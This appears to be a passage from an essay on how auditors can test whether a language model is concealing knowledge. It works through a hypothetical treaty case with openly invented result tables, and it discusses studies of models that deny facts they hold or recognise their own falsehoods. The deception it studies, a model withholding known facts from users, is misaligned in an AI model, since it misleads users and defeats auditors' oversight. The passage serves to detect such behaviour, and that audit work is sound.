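Suppose an auditor has the weights of a model that denies any knowledge of the Treaty of Lindmark. The auditor first removes any instructions the developer adds to the prompt. If the model then describes the treaty correctly, the denial came from those instructions, not from a gap in the pretraining data or from training to conceal the treaty.

If the model maintains its denial, the auditor could ask for the exact date of the treaty 1,000 times. A model that picked days at random from the 1870s would have about a 24 percent chance of being right at least once, so one correct answer would be weak evidence that the model knows the date, but twenty would be hard to explain by luck. Gekhman and colleagues' results show that even a complete lack of correct answers would not prove ignorance.

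A single event gives too little evidence, so the auditor tests 200 real river treaties, 200 invented ones with similar names, and 200 other real treaties that appear about as often on the web. Each multiple-choice question asks for a treaty's year and has four options. The table shows three invented sets of results.

| Test | Gap | Taught silence | Poor recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies knowing real river treaties | 90% | 98% | 55% |
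| Denies knowing invented river treaties | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Score on river treaties | 26% | 11% | 41% |
| Score on other treaties | 70% | 70% | 42% |
| River score after training on unrelated text | 27% | 66% | 42% |
| River score after training on dates of other river treaties | 28% | 68% | 45% |

In the first column, the model treats real river treaties like invented ones and scores at chance. It does well on other treaties, so it isn't just bad at history. Neither kind of training helps, although both can bring back suppressed knowledge. These results suggest a gap, but they don't show whether a developer made it on purpose.

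The second model's results fit the pattern of a model trained to withhold what it knows. It denies real treaties more often than invented ones, so it can tell them apart. Its score of 11 percent is also too low for guessing, which would score between 19 and 31 percent nineteen times in twenty. Training it on unrelated text restores most of the answers, even though that text contains none of the dates.

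The third model recognises many of the real treaties but recalls their dates poorly. It does equally badly on river treaties and the other group, so neither a gap in the training data nor taught silence is a good explanation.

Real results may be less clear. Training might teach a model to refuse questions about all river treaties, including invented ones, or to choose options at random. The first three rows would then suggest a gap, and the auditor would have to rely on the two training tests. Those tests need a comparison with a model known to lack the dates, because the training in them might itself teach tricks for choosing among options.

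The outcome may also be mixed. If training on unrelated text raised the score from 26 to 40 percent, the formula for partly filtered topics would give λ*e* = (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.2. The model would have known at least about 20 percent of the dates, give or take 9 points. If the same training had recovered 90 percent of the known facts on an unfiltered subject with the same refusals, the estimate of λ would be about 22 percent. Most likely, the filter would have missed some of the text containing the dates, and the model would also have been refusing to answer.

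If the score stayed at 35 percent throughout, the model could also be using cues in the options or inferring dates from related text. The auditor could check whether it did better on treaties whose dates other documents help to narrow down. If the training corpus is public, searching it for the treaties would be more direct than any of these tests. Finding the almanac entry would show that the model had a chance to learn the date, but it may not have learned it.

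### Whether holding back implies intent

The tests can show that a model holds a fact and that something keeps it out of the answers, but not why. Gekhman and colleagues' models failed to state facts that nobody wanted hidden, the Qwen models had been trained in a way that discouraged certain answers, and the forecasting models were following an instruction. An auditor might find a gap between stored and stated knowledge in all three cases.

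The Qwen models can recognise their own falsehoods, which shows that the information is available when they judge an answer. They may not use it when writing one, so this ability is not enough to establish that their behaviour is dishonest, the description Casademunt and colleagues give it. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data, with no special emphasis on honesty, also made the models more truthful. This would be surprising if they had a goal of deceiving users, but it fits a shallow habit that further training easily disrupts.

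Withholding would be better evidence of intent if it depended on the consequences of revealing the fact. An auditor could ask for the same fact in some situations where revealing it would help a goal and others where it would harm that goal, including situations unlike any in the model's training. If the model withheld the fact only when revealing it would harm the goal, a fixed habit would not explain the behaviour well. Even then, training might have rewarded behaviour that happened to follow this pattern, and philosophers would disagree about whether to call the result an intention.

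Evidence that a model is concealing knowledge doesn't show that its developer intended it to. A developer may deliberately train a model to avoid a subject, but the model could also learn evasive answers from another model's example answers or from pretraining text that avoids the subject. Training records could establish whether the evasion was deliberate, which tests of the finished model cannot do.

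An auditor can warn users that a model is withholding facts it knows, even if the auditor hasn't established intent. Intent matters more for predicting what the model will do elsewhere. If a model denies river treaties out of habit, the denials will probably stay close to that subject, but a model that withholds facts to serve a goal might do so on any subject that affects the goal.
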